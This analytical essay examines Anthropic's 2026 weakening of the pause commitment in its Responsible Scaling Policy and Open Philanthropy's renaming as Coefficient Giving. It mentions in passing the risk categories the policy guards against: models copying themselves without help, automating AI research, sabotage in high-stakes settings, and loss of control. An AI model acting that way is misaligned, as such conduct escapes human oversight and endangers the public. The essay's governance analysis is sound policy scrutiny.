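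In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment at the centre of its Responsible Scaling Policy but kept the policy's title. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said that its mission remained the same. Both organizations published long explanations, which need to be read with caution because they are accounts of the organizations' own motives.

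### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic based the policy's numbered levels on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level matched certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 applied to models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. Anthropic left the higher levels for later.

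Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It would test for danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, a model that would become dangerous at 600 units would trigger the warning at 100. If Anthropic tested it at 99 units and found nothing, the next test would come at 396, before the model became dangerous.

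If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would stop training unless it already had the next level's safeguards, and would check whether the test had been set too cautiously. If the model was close to the danger point, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that point, the company would lock away the model's weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

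Anthropic would judge its models as if other companies' models did not exist, since a catastrophic risk from those "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It wanted to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". It could imagine substantially loosening its commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

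Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, so the pause commitment was always revocable. But Anthropic gave outsiders good reason to rely on it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

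### Early revisions and the rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic loosened several details before it changed the pause commitment itself. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. In its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. Anthropic dropped the margin three weeks before Trump's election, so the new administration cannot be the reason.

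In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from that May, criticized this change. The same month, Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards but no longer required them to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

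The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated the safeguards it planned to adopt whatever its rivals did from a more demanding set that it recommended to the whole industry. The company wrote of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
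|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Danger from rivals' models | No excuse for danger from Anthropic's | Can help to justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic must have them, alone if necessary | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry |
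| Safety goals | Conditions for training and release | Adds public targets, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months |

The two remaining commitments to delay apply only to very capable models, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress. They also do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

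In other respects the new policy requires more of the company. The risk reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If a report covers a very capable model and the public version omits important information, an outside expert with no financial interest in Anthropic must review it. In April the company gave the trust the power to request such reviews and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the reasoning about unilateral commitments.

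### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement: it could not clearly tell when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could hardly meet the higher-level requirements alone.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of the first problem. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models tended to come out before such studies finished. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, partly confirmed this account. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, he said that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the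 models' abilities, and that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode".

Ambiguity is a good reason to abandon fixed thresholds but a weaker one to abandon the pause. Anthropic wrote that in unclear cases it had adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. It could have kept doing so, though this would sometimes have meant pausing for a danger that turned out not to exist. Such unnecessary pauses were probably about to become more likely. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence.

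Anthropic also pointed to the difficulty of the higher requirements. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, which called protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". But in 2023 the company had already warned that the higher levels might need technical breakthroughs, and had said it would pause if they did not come. To its credit, Anthropic chose not to define the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

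The argument about competitors turns these difficulties into a case against pausing. Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

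The argument is coherent, but it assumes that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the race. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic's refusal in 2023 to treat rivals' models as an excuse guarded against this kind of reasoning. The new policy does make the reasoning more visible, because when Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals in a high-risk situation, it must describe their conduct and what it did itself to encourage regulation.

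### Competition, profit and the opponents of regulation

Critics mostly blamed commercial pressure. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety described a continuing trend of frontier companies weakening their safety commitments "as profit incentives grow", and noted that more than a million people a day had recently been signing up with Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Journal's explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He added that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word.

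Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The critics and the company therefore disagree mainly about whether Anthropic gave way to this pressure to protect its revenue or to keep its influence over a dangerous technology. The rewritten commitment fits both motives equally well. So does Anthropic's support for laws that bind all large developers, because such laws would also stop rivals from overtaking it.

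Anthropic's conduct when safety cost it money is more informative. In April 2026, two months after giving up its general promise to delay dangerous releases, it withheld Mythos from the public. This counts somewhat against the view that only revenue mattered. But delaying one release costs much less than stopping all training, so it does not show whether Anthropic would accept a long pause if that meant losing its place at the frontier.

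Competitive pressure on Anthropic is different from pressure by opponents of regulation. A rival puts pressure on Anthropic by releasing a better model, whatever the rival thinks of regulation. Opponents would have had to ask Anthropic to give up its pause commitment or threaten it for keeping the commitment, and there is no record of either. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz objected to binding laws, but a voluntary pause by Anthropic would not have harmed the rival companies they had invested in and might have helped some of them.

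The opponents may still have contributed indirectly by helping to prevent federal rules for all developers. Without such rules, Anthropic's rivals were free to carry on during a pause, which is presumably part of what the company meant by the political climate. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to reach the higher levels in cooperation with governments. But licensing had stalled in Congress before the opposition was well organized, so the opponents were not solely responsible for the absence of federal rules.

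In the same document that withdrew its pause commitment, Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. It thought national regulation might be one way to do this, which is close to the licensing that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 and later disowned. If Anthropic had wanted to placate the opposition, it would probably have asked less of governments. Its vocabulary did not become more cautious either. In February it called one category of risk "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and by July it called it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which refers more plainly to loss of control.

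California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, may also have given the company a reason to promise less, because the state can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The evidence that the law influenced the rewrite is weak, though, because Anthropic did not mention this reason and keeps the commitments that the law requires in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

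The Pentagon was putting pressure on Anthropic in the same week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to relax the safeguards on its models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Enterprise AI World reported this ultimatum and the policy change together but did not show that one caused the other. A causal link is doubtful because Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, which concerned military use of its models, and he is not known to have mentioned the pause commitment it gave up. Anthropic also published its first risk report and safety goals with the rewritten policy, and it can hardly have produced all three in a few days.

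This refusal shows how Anthropic's position differed from that of the renamed government bodies. Lutnick could change the US institute's name and duties by announcing them, whereas Hegseth could punish Anthropic but not rewrite its policy. The company's leaders chose to drop the pause commitment, mainly because of competition and partly because they had learned that their thresholds did not work well. The evidence that they did so to accommodate the organized opposition is weak.

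In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, welcomed the change with reservations. It preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself.

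### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy announced its new name on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its AI safety grants were part of a much larger programme that also covered malaria, housing policy and farm animals.

Open Philanthropy said it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving mainly because it now worked with many donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its director of communications cited a fund of more than $125 million from a dozen partners to fight lead poisoning, and another of more than $120 million for economic growth. Outsiders still treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, and people also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations. The word "Open" no longer suited it either. In 2014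 the word had stood partly for an unusual degree of transparency, and staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they had since found this impractical.

The figures support the explanation about donors. Chief executive Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving (2025) that the organization directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Coefficient Giving (2025) also described the new name as marking a move from one main partner to several.

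In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through another nonprofit, the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that one billionaire's foundation was steering lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, possibly to the benefit of the leading AI companies. Some of these critics wanted more regulation of AI, so not all of them belonged to the organized opposition.

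No public evidence links the new name to these attacks. The communications director's account does not mention them, though an organization that changed its name to escape criticism would be unlikely to say so. The timing is inconclusive. The director began reviewing the organization's public image after joining in summer 2024, and its leaders first debated a new name in February 2025. Both dates fall after the Politico article, but they are also consistent with the growth in outside donors as the reason, since the lead fund dates from 2024.

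The name itself is better evidence. When the British and American governments renamed their institutes, they removed the word "safety", which some people disliked. "Open Philanthropy" didn't mention AI or safety, so replacing it removed nothing that opponents had objected to. A new name could still have helped the organization leave a bad reputation behind, but if that was the aim, its leaders would have been unwise to advertise their AI work at the launch. Berger listed that work among their main achievements, writing that from 2015 they had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". He also wrote that AI could pose unprecedented risks and that there was only a "narrow window" for technical and policy safeguards. He argued that competition leads private companies to invest too little in safety.

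Coefficient Giving appears to have continued its work on AI. Its December newsletter, the first under the new name, featured AI safety research (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and in 2026 it was still the main funder of Transformer. Neither fact shows whether its AI grants grew or shrank, or whether it moved money from policy to technical research.

That comparison has also become harder for outsiders to make. When the organization changed its name, it also turned its programmes into separate funds that other donors can join. Each fund now presents its own selection of featured grants, instead of all grants appearing in one central database. A donor can now pay for work on lead poisoning without supporting AI safety. This would be convenient if the AI work were controversial, but any body that serves many donors would want to offer such a choice.
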